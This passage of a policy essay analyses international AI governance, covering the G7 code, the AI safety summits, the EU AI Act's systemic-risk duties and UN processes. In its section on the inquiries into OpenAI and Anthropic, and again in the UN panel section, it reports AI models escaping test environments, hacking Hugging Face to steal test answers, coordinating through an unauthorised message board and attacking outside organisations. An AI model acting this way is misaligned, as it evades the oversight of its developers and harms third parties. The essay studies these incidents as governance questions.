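Participation is voluntary. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD emphasises that it neither endorses nor certifies the organisations it lists. A listing therefore shows only that a company answered the questions, and readers must judge for themselves whether it does what it says. Because the answers are public, a former employee or a journalist may contradict a company that exaggerates. Competitors can also compare their practices, the kind of openness that Askell and colleagues hoped would build trust. But careful companies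 have the most reason to volunteer, so the reports probably reveal least about the developers that other firms worry about.

### The reasons officials gave

If the collective action explanation is right, officials should have said that competition was stopping companies or countries from being careful on their own. Britain's deputy prime minister came closest to saying this in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023), six weeks before the summit. He described "a globally competitive race" in which companies and countries would push ahead as far and as fast as possible. He expected every nation to protect its strategic advantage, but said the most important actions would be international.

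Dowden made most of the argument but did not propose slowing the race. He dismissed the experts who had called for a pause that spring, saying "I do not believe we can hold back the tide".

Sunak made a similar point in October. He said that developers had incentives "to compete to build the best models, quickest", and should not be left to check their own work. He wanted the British government to test models itself. He rejected a "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His main argument for a summit was that AI "does not respect borders" and that governments had no shared understanding of its risks. The race between companies was not his main argument, since a national testing body needs no agreement with other countries.

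Harm that crosses borders is a good reason to cooperate, but it creates a collective action problem only when states also gain by not cooperating. If a careless American company can endanger people in Kenya, Kenya wants the company to test its models, but Washington may gain by letting it skip the tests, for instance because Chinese competitors are skipping them too. The Bletchley Declaration described the cross-border harm but did not mention competition between companies or countries. Participants in the session on loss of control came closer to the issue of competition when they discussed tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause. They noted that such measures would depend on whether governments could stop "bad actors" from getting round them.

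The evidence from the G7 is also mixed. In their statement on the code, the leaders spoke of the need "to manage risks and to protect individuals, society, and our shared principles" (G7, 2023). Boulanin and colleagues write that the drafters wanted companies to compete on equal terms, which is collective action reasoning, but they quote no drafter. The American developer Inflection AI was more explicit. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, it supported the code because it built on promises that firms had made at the White House in July and ensured that these would apply globally. A firm that has accepted limits has an obvious interest in its foreign competitors accepting them too.

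### Publicity, prestige and competing rules

The shock of generative AI better explains the timing. Sunak announced the summit about six months after ChatGPT's release and less than three months after the pause letter. He and Dowden both quoted a statement in which hundreds of experts ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak promised the public "peace of mind" several times in one speech.

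Public alarm does not fully explain the choice of subject. A government that mainly wanted to reassure voters might have concentrated on jobs or online fraud. Sunak's government had published an analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Ministers may have acted because they believed these warnings, whether or not headlines or competition also influenced them.

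Sunak openly sought standing for Britain. In *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he said he wanted the country to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". He also wanted it to be the best place in the world to start and invest in technology companies, and argued in October that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs. These aims help explain why Britain held a summit with heads of government and famous executives instead of, for example, proposing a resolution in the First Committee, but they do not explain why 27 other countries signed the result.

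Governments were also competing to write the rules. President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI on the day the G7 published its code, the EU was close to agreeing its AI Act, and China had its own Global AI Governance Initiative. Each government had reason to want everyone else to start from its approach, although the texts did not necessarily conflict. According to the chair's summary, participants expected the G7 code to serve as a baseline for leading developers.

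The agreements are better evidence than the speeches, and none of them combined participation by the main competitors, the United States and China, with checks on compliance. Both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, which had no checks. The testing agreement had the beginnings of checks, but China was not a party to it. The G7 code had no checks and did not include China. As Sunak argued, states may have needed a shared view of the risks before they could negotiate anything stronger. If so, the later summits should have brought more substantial commitments.

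### Seoul and the safety institutes

South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024. The ministers of 27 states and the EU supported a statement that broadened the focus beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that China did not join them, for reasons that remain unclear. Some commentators suggested that Beijing might see the summits as promoting a Western-centric view of how to govern AI.

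Companies promised more than ministers did. Sixteen of them, including Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, Naver of South Korea and the main American companies, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set out how it assesses and reduces large-scale risks from its models, and was expected to report on its progress at the next summit. For the two-firm problem, this mattered more than another ministerial statement because some of the firms competing across borders had now made the same promise. But the promise was voluntary, and each company was to carry it out by itself.

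At Seoul, ten states and the EU also agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led to an international network of safety institutes, and the United States hosted its first official meeting that November. Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea and later France announced such institutes at the summits. An institute can give a government its own source of expertise, and the network lets members share methods, which is useful because many states have nobody who can test a model. A year later, Boulanin and colleagues found that the network was still in its early stages and many institutes were still working out their mandates.

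The summits also produced a scientific assessment, loosely modelled on the reports of the UN's climate panel. At Bletchley, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead a large group of experts in writing it. They presented an interim version in Seoul.

### Paris, India and the dispute over safety

France, in collaboration with India, held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The organisers wanted to look beyond frontier models and catastrophic risks to the benefits of AI and who would share in them. The final declaration's six priorities included wider access to AI, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Safety and security appeared in one priority, alongside openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics.

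*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes two opposite reactions. In one, people who had hoped for commitments on advanced AI thought the organisers had downgraded safety. They pointed out that Bengio had completed the full report but could present it only at side events, and that the programme gave companies no clear opportunity to account for the promises they had made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, urged states not to sign.

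Others had disliked the earlier focus on advanced AI and welcomed the chance to discuss existing problems, such as large models' energy use, biased results and poor performance outside the English-speaking world. They also liked the EU's announcement of new public investment in AI research, which would make the field less dependent on companies. Some of them could reasonably say that Bletchley's participants had raised such concerns too, since the session on AI in society had described the effects of existing models on democracy and equality as an "existential threat".

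Both sides were partly right, but neither the Bletchley agenda nor the Paris one suited international security particularly well. The Bletchley organisers had treated election interference as secondary, which a broader summit could have corrected, but none of the six Paris priorities was specifically about misuse. The loss of follow-up on company promises did more harm to collective action, because a firm is less likely to keep a burdensome promise if nobody asks about it.

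Sixty-two states, including China, signed the declaration, as did the African Union and the EU. The United States and Britain did not. Observers attributed the American refusal to the new administration's opposition to regulation. At the summit, Vice President J. D. Vance argued that some of the safeguards companies had adopted were partisan and harmed innovation. Britain cited concerns about national security and "global governance". Its refusal surprised many people because it had started the summit series, and commentators suspected that it disapproved of the new agenda and wanted to stay close to the United States.

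The change in American policy is some evidence against the collective action explanation. Companies were racing at least as hard in 2025 as in 2023, so a government that had acted because of the race had just as much reason to continue, but the new administration saw the race mainly as something to win.

India hosted the next meeting in February 2026. Its title, the AI Impact Summit, again left out the word "safety". Bruun and colleagues report that some commentators saw India's role as host and China's signature in Paris as signs that both countries wanted more influence over how the world governs AI.

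## The European Union's AI Act

Companies and governments made promises at Bletchley and Seoul that nobody could enforce. The EU can pass laws that bind companies, and no single member state can block most laws on its common market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law on AI on 21 April 2021. By the time the law entered into force on 1 August 2024, lawmakers had added binding duties concerning the misuse of the most capable civilian models. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most rules elsewhere were still ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

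### What the Commission proposed in 2021

According to its recitals, collected in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), the proposal was meant to improve the EU's internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, for example software that ranks job applicants. Chatbots would have to make clear that they were not human, and people who made deepfakes would have to label them. Most other systems would face no new duties.

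This approach suits software built for one job better than a language model that can draft both job adverts and extortion letters. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. If a company built such a model into a recruitment tool, the duties fell mainly on whoever sold the tool, even though the model's developer knew far more about what the model could do.

The proposal required providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", much as the OECD's principles recommended, but it did not mention the danger that misuse posed to international security. Its high-risk list did not include systems that might help somebody make a weapon, so the list would not have covered the drug-discovery software that proposed nerve agents in 2021.

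The military exclusion does not explain this omission. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) shows that the Commission excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". As with the Council of Europe's convention, lawmakers could still regulate civilian models that criminals might abuse.

### How general-purpose models came into the law

In November 2021, the Council of the European Union (2021), where member governments negotiate, first widened the Act's exclusions to include national security, because the EU's founding treaty leaves that to each member state.

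A year later the governments agreed to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. General-purpose AI was already in the negotiations before ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) dates the formal adoption to 6 December, but Agence Europe reported an agreed position on 18 November. The governments were dividing responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that built products on it, and were not concerned with attackers.

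The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. It wanted to place duties directly on the developers of large models, including a duty to reduce foreseeable risks to safety and democracy. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. France and Germany both had promising developers, so they seem to have been reluctant to burden their own firms, as one would expect in a collective action problem. Between 6 and 8 December 2023, the negotiators agreed on binding duties and a code of practice that companies could use to meet them.

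The lawmakers gave their fullest explanation for regulating these models in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*. They feared that models could lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help attackers find and exploit software flaws, or interfere with critical infrastructure. They attributed these concerns to "international approaches" and referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The non-binding Bletchley Declaration, agreed five weeks before the final talks, contains the same phrase, so it seems to have supplied some of the reasoning for the Act.

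Recital 110 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not mention competition between developers. Elsewhere in the Act, lawmakers wrote that foreign and European providers should face the same rules "to ensure a level playing field". They also warned that different national laws could fragment the EU's market. Such fragmentation is a coordination problem, but the lawmakers were worried about barriers to trade, not about a race in which companies skip tests.

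### What counts as systemic risk

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The definition, quoted in *Article 55*, covers models that significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", for instance through the many products other companies build on one model.

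Lawmakers needed a simple way to identify such models, so they chose the amount of computation used in training and set the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach it. Parliament had wanted a lower threshold and the Council one ten times higher. Because computation is only a rough measure of danger, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its training data and number of business users.

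Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission. Under Article 55 they must also:

- evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, including tests in which people try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against hackers and thieves.

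By the standard applied to the other forums, these duties count as action on misuse, and they are binding. But they apply only to general-purpose models, which excludes the 2021 drug-discovery software and the software in a camera drone. They are also limited to risks "at Union level", so a provider need not assess how its model might affect an election in Kenya, although a safeguard built for Europe will often work there too.

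The final military exclusion depends on a system's use. A company that sells the same system to armies and civilian customers must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply to an army's use of that system for defence. Lawmakers justified the exclusion partly by arguing that public international law was the "more appropriate legal framework" for the use of lethal force, although states in Geneva were still far from agreeing on new rules for such force.

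The Act also offers limited protection against political deepfakes. It requires those who deploy AI to disclose deepfakes, but its definition of a deployer excludes people using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". A private citizen who faked a recording of a politician might therefore have no duty to label it, and someone trying to swing an election would probably not comply anyway. The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect, and this safeguard does not depend on the faker's honesty.

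### Testing a model for help with biological weapons

The Commission published the Code of Practice for General-purpose AI Models in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners for about a year. Bruun and colleagues list the four risks that its chapter on safety and security tells developers to assess by default:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
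- help with cyberattacks
- loss of control, in which humans can no longer change a model or shut it down
- harmful manipulation of people.

Suppose a company has trained a model above the threshold and is assessing its biological risk. It might begin with a plausible attacker, such as somebody with a little laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen but keeps failing at the practical steps. The company could then ask 40 biology students to attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, 20 with the model and 20 without it, as in the hacking test described for the G7's code. If 11 students succeed with the model and three without it, the model has raised the success rate from 15 to 55 per cent.

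The company must compare this result with a limit it set beforehand. If it had decided that doubling the success rate would be unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards and have experts try to get round them before releasing the model. It would also have to consider theft and publication of the model, because anyone with a copy might be able to remove the safeguards.

If the company then judged the remaining risk acceptable, it would send the Commission's AI Office a report on its tests and its reasons for release.

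A developer sets its own limit under the G7's code, as it does in the EU, but an EU regulator can ask for the evidence, reject it and impose a penalty. A company still has some reason to choose a lenient limit, and the AI Office needs enough biologists and engineers to notice when one does.

In November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI said the Code, like the G7's code, was too general. Bruun and colleagues, a group that includes two of the same three researchers, wrote in the next SIPRI Yearbook that the Code provides "clear guidance" and a common framework. Both descriptions are partly right. Developers now have a shared list of dangers and a shared procedure, but they must still design an experiment like the one with the students.

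### A voluntary code and binding duties

Boulanin and colleagues also wrote that the Act's requirements for general-purpose AI, which it imposes "via the Code of Practice", are voluntary, with "no financial sanctions attached to cases of non-compliance". That description is accurate for the Code but misleading about the Act.

A provider may decline to sign the Code, but the duties in Article 55 still bind it. Under the article, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Those that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission can fine any provider that breaches the duties.

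By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed the code of practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused, citing "legal uncertainties", and no Chinese company had signed. If Meta or a Chinese developer offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it still has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI.

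The timing of SIPRI's report makes the mistake easier to understand. The duties had applied since 2 August 2025, but lawmakers had allowed a year without fines. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only in August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

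Companies did win some concessions. Boulanin and colleagues report that they lobbied against a legal requirement to test whether their models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and that member states accepted the Code on condition that it was voluntary. One reported reason was that testing methods were too immature to make compulsory. That is a fair argument against writing a particular test into law, since a better one may exist a year later, but a much weaker argument against requiring companies to test at all. The Act kept the general requirement to test.

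### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious cases arose from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and carried out the hack to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

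Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

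Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. To protect science, lawmakers excluded research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

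There are several arguments on the other side. Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess risks that may come from development. If one of the models was already on sale in Europe, its provider already had duties for that model and could hardly escape them by running another test. Internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If a company builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market unless several conditions are met, including that the model poses no systemic risk.

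*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This argument is less convincing here because the term refers to trials that a developer deliberately conducts outside the laboratory, and these models were supposed to stay inside. Still, it would be odd if the law gave a developer more protection because its containment had failed.

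The outcome may therefore depend on whether each model was already on the market when it escaped. If none had been, the exemption would be a serious weakness in the Act, because a model can damage other people's systems before it reaches the market.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on 6 December. The Commission has not fined either company or found that either broke the law.

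### Whether one bloc's law is enough

In the two-firm example, one government's fine left its own firm worse off than a foreign competitor. The EU largely avoids this disadvantage inside its own market by applying the Act to every provider that sells there, so American and Chinese developers that want European customers must test their models just as European developers must. The AI Office enforces the duties centrally, so member states cannot attract developers by being lenient.

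The penalty determines how far this changes a company's choice. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected to gain €1 billion by releasing a model early, it might rush even if it were certain to be fined. But the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. If the company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, that could put up to €4 billion a year at risk and give it a much stronger reason to test.

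Large developers told Boulanin and colleagues that heavy regulation could "stifle innovation" and give an advantage to competitors in countries with weaker rules. Academics and campaigners replied that without a legal minimum, companies would race to release products without adequate checks. The companies' argument is weaker when their main competitors also sell in Europe, because all of them must then pay for the tests. But a competitor with a large home market could do without European customers, skip the tests, spend the money on a better model and win business in Asia or Africa.

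If a developer released an untested model only outside the EU, part of the security problem would move there with it, and a gang there could still use the model against a European hospital. The Act applies to some foreign systems when their output is "intended to be used in the Union", but a developer that never meant to serve Europe could deny that intention, and the gang would ignore the law.

Even so, companies that sell worldwide have a reason to test a model once and use the same safeguards everywhere. People outside Europe then benefit from a law their governments did not pass. How often this happens depends on developers, who could instead delay a European release or switch off some safeguards for customers elsewhere.

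The Act imposes similar duties on competing firms and provides a way to check compliance, as we would expect if the collective action explanation were right. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Mistral is the only European company among the signatories named above, so Europe could impose these duties with less burden on its own industry than the United States could. The Act would therefore also make sense if the EU wanted influence over foreign companies that its own could not yet match.

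European governments are competing in AI as well as regulating it. In an April 2025 strategy, the Commission described the "race for leadership in AI" as far from over and promised very large computing centres for training advanced models. In another strategy that October, it included defence among 11 sectors where it wanted to speed up the use of AI. Bruun and colleagues call the inclusion of defence a departure from the EU's habit of separating civilian and military AI.

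Late in 2025 the Commission also proposed to simplify the AI Act and slow its introduction. It cited delays in appointing national authorities and writing technical standards, while some commentators attributed the proposal to intense lobbying by the United States and companies. The resulting amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on systemic risk, which the Commission gained the power to enforce a few days later.

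## The United Nations since July 2023

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, and most governments had no part in writing it. But almost every state belongs to the United Nations. The UN Security Council can impose duties on all of them if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes the decision. The General Assembly gives every member a vote, but its resolutions on security are only recommendations.

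### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Britain held the Security Council's monthly presidency in July 2023 and called the Council's first formal meeting on AI for 18 July. Boulanin attributes the choice of subject partly to ChatGPT's success and to that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Publicity therefore seems to explain much of the meeting's timing.

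Secretary-General António Guterres told the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) that both "military and non-military applications of AI could have very serious consequences". He warned of malicious use by terrorists, criminals and states, of accidental security risks, and of disinformation that could destabilise whole societies. He said AI-assisted cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He thought AI would be hard to govern because the public already had powerful models, the tools could cross borders with little trace, and private companies led the field.

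Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, gave the Council a similar warning five years later. He said a system that helps people understand biology may also help them create biological weapons, and that users find purposes for a system that its developers never expected. He compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion.

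Clark said governments should not leave AI to "a small number of firms competing with one another in the marketplace". This is close to the collective action argument, but he did not claim that competition made firms careless. He was mainly concerned that nobody had standards for testing the most advanced models for misuse, so companies knew much more about their products than the governments trying to regulate them. He wanted governments to invest in testing before attempting grand policies.

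Several states spoke directly about the misuse of civilian AI. Britain said AI could help states and non-state groups seek weapons of mass destruction. China said misuse by terrorists or extremists would pose a significant threat to international peace and security. Japan had co-hosted a UN event on that subject a month earlier. The United Arab Emirates mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure but warned against rules that would hold back emerging countries. The United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023).

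Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023) reports that Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, wanted experts to discuss the science for several years first and believed that specialised forums were already doing so. His argument had some merit for military AI, since talks on autonomous weapons had been going on for a decade, but it was much weaker for a chatbot that helps a terrorist, because neither those talks nor the UN's 2021 cyber reports had dealt with such systems.

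Guterres separated AI in general from peace and security more in his proposals than in his description of the risks. For AI in general, he welcomed the idea of a new UN body that would administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance", and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one model. On peace and security, he asked for norms on military AI, a treaty banning some autonomous weapons by 2026, and a framework for governments' use of AI against terrorism. None of these three proposals dealt with terrorists' own use of civilian AI.

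Another speaker, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI. The group would have let members keep pursuing the subject when the presidency passed from one country to the next.

### From an informal meeting to frontier AI

China had already convened an informal meeting of Council members in May 2021 on how emerging technologies affect peace and security. Members use such "Arria-formula" meetings to hear from experts outside the formal agenda, and the UN keeps no official record of them. The meeting is evidence that China, a permanent member, regarded new technology as the Council's business 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. But its subject was so broad that it counts, at most, as a mention of the risks of civilian AI.

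The United States called the Council's second formal meeting on AI, in December 2024, and South Korea called the third, on 24 September 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that South Korea wanted an exchange of views on the Council's role, without a decision. Speakers discussed misuse and loss of control, much as they had in 2023. South Korea also used the meeting to launch an expert report on military AI.

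The US administration and its position both changed in the nine months between the two meetings. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the 2025 debate, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

France called a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. France argued that the subject was within the Council's remit because AI gives more people access to expertise that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends in cyber security, biology and chemistry. That argument applies to civilian models at least as much as to military ones.

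Three company heads spoke, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes their proposals. Altman asked for fast reporting of incidents and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate advanced models.

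The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons Amodei mentioned, however they are designed. In 2004 the Council added resolution 1540, which requires all states to prohibit non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A new agreement would therefore add little unless it required developers to test their models or refuse certain requests. But resolution 1540 shows that the permanent members can agree on binding duties when they all fear the same attacker.

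States were far from agreement when the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026. Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the meeting, reports that he also said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative accepted that humans must control AI, but wanted each state to choose its own controls and any international dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments.

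The Council also took up AI through its work on terrorism. On 11 September 2026 its members met to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that speakers were expected to focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms. Members were due to adopt their first joint statement on terrorism in five years. Talks over which groups to name and what to say about new technology were reportedly tense, even though terrorism is where the permanent members' interests overlap most.

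### How the General Assembly divided the subject

Only five delegations mentioned AI in their speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in 2022, compared with 128 of 194 speakers in 2026, according to figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. This increase supports SIPRI's view that governments' attention changed around 2023. The Assembly responded with two separate lines of work on AI.

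The work on civilian AI began with resolution 78/265, which the United States sponsored and the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution applies to AI systems "in the non-military domain". It recognises that people may design or use AI maliciously, but treats this mainly as an obstacle to sustainable development.

Guterres had meanwhile appointed an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies and civil society. The body consulted more than 2,000 people and published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, just before world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact annexed to it. Bruun and colleagues write that both documents build on the advisory body's recommendations.

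The Pact and the Compact are parts of one resolution, but they treat AI separately. In the Compact, states agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The Pact's chapter on peace and security covers autonomous weapons and the risks of military AI. It is unclear which of the two covers the misuse of civilian AI.

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the new bodies would work. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the result of those talks, without a vote. The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet with companies, researchers and others. Both bodies' mandates cover non-military AI.

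The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Of the models Guterres named in 2023, the panel therefore resembles the UN's climate panel more than the atomic energy agency. Neither new body can inspect a laboratory or require a company to hand over test results.

The military track began with resolution 79/239 on AI "in the military domain", which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored after their summits on the subject. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 5 abstentions. Russia objected, among other things, that another process would fragment the existing talks and that the text reflected the views of a limited group of states.

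Bruun and colleagues point out that the resolution largely follows the summits' 2024 blueprint but omits the blueprint's reference to weapons of mass destruction, the only part that would have covered the misuse of a civilian model.

The resolution asked Guterres to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Thirty-one member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. His June 2025 report mentions "malicious use" among the challenges and lists 11 priorities for further talks, including compliance with international law, autonomy in the use of force and the sharing of good practice. The priority that comes closest to covering civilian developers calls for national regulation, partly to make sure that private companies comply with international law.

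In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. This time the United States also voted against. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), most states at the exchanges, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, wanted a permanent UN process on military AI. Many preferred a working group open to all members. They suggested topics for it that included the design of responsible military systems and measures to build confidence between states.

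### An armed group with a civilian model

An armed group fighting a government might use a commercial chatbot to rewrite the software of camera drones so that they can find army vehicles on their own. Which line of UN work would cover this depends on what makes an AI system "military".

| What decides whether AI is military | Panel and Global Dialogue | Talks on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot was made for | Covered | Not covered |
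| Who uses it | Probably covered, because the group is not a state's army | Probably not covered |
| What it is used for | Not covered | Covered |

One of the two lines covers the case whichever test diplomats choose, but nothing requires both groups of diplomats to choose the same test. Those working on civilian AI can call the case military because of the planned attack, while those working on military AI can call it civilian because of the chatbot and its manufacturer. Both groups would be reading their mandates reasonably, but neither would discuss the case.

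If the drones attack without anyone approving the target, they are autonomous weapons, which resolution 79/239 left to other talks.

The diplomats who discuss military AI could take up the case, and they know a good deal about armed groups and the law of war, but their discussions mostly concern what a state should require of its own forces. An obvious way to prevent this attack would be for the developer to test whether the chatbot gives such help and train it to refuse. The Global Dialogue could more easily discuss developers' duties. But Assembly members want the Dialogue to help achieve the UN's development goals and close "the digital divides between and within countries", so members would have to divide its time between the drones and access to computing power and education.

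The Security Council doesn't face this classification problem, because its mandate is international peace and security whether the technology is civilian or military. Any member could raise the case there, but it would then need to persuade the five permanent members to act.

### What the panel and the Dialogue have done about security

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members early in 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report for the AI safety summits, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. They presented a preliminary report shortly before the Global Dialogue's first full meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to a United Nations transcript.

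The panel has addressed security issues despite its non-military mandate. In September it published a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In it, the panel examined July's attack on Hugging Face and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The case fell within the mandate because no army was involved. A similar accident could affect relations between states if it hit a foreign government's network.

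A few days later Bengio addressed the Security Council. According to Xinhua, he named three major threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. A scientist from the non-military panel was therefore advising the Security Council within months of his appointment. The panel can evidently study the misuse of civilian models, but it can't tell anyone how to respond.

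Security features less in the Global Dialogue. At its launch in New York in September 2025, delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military side, according to the Arms Control Association. The mandate does include human oversight and the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, so a government could raise misuse under either heading. Four months after the July meeting, Guterres was still asking states to agree on common minimum standards and testing methods, so the meeting had not settled the main questions about safety.

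### Whether the division was worth it

Separating civilian from military AI made agreement easier. The Assembly adopted the main texts on civilian AI without a vote, while Russia, and later also the United States, opposed its resolutions on military AI. Governments with advanced armed forces would have been unlikely to let a panel of 40 outside experts examine their targeting software. If one mandate had covered both subjects, those governments could have spent years arguing over it, as they did in the autonomous weapons talks, and developing countries would have waited longer for help with ordinary uses of AI.

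This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Assembly could have outvoted a few objecting states and adopted a broader mandate. Adopting a text without a vote offers the hope that the most important countries will take part, but here it did not keep the United States involved. American diplomats let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025, then stayed away from the Dialogue's launch a month later.

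States could have protected their defence secrets by excluding only their own armed forces from the mandate, and still asked the panel and the Dialogue to consider how criminals and armed groups misuse civilian models. The Bletchley summit did roughly this in 2023. The UN texts instead exclude "military" uses without defining the word, so no forum is clearly responsible for this risk.

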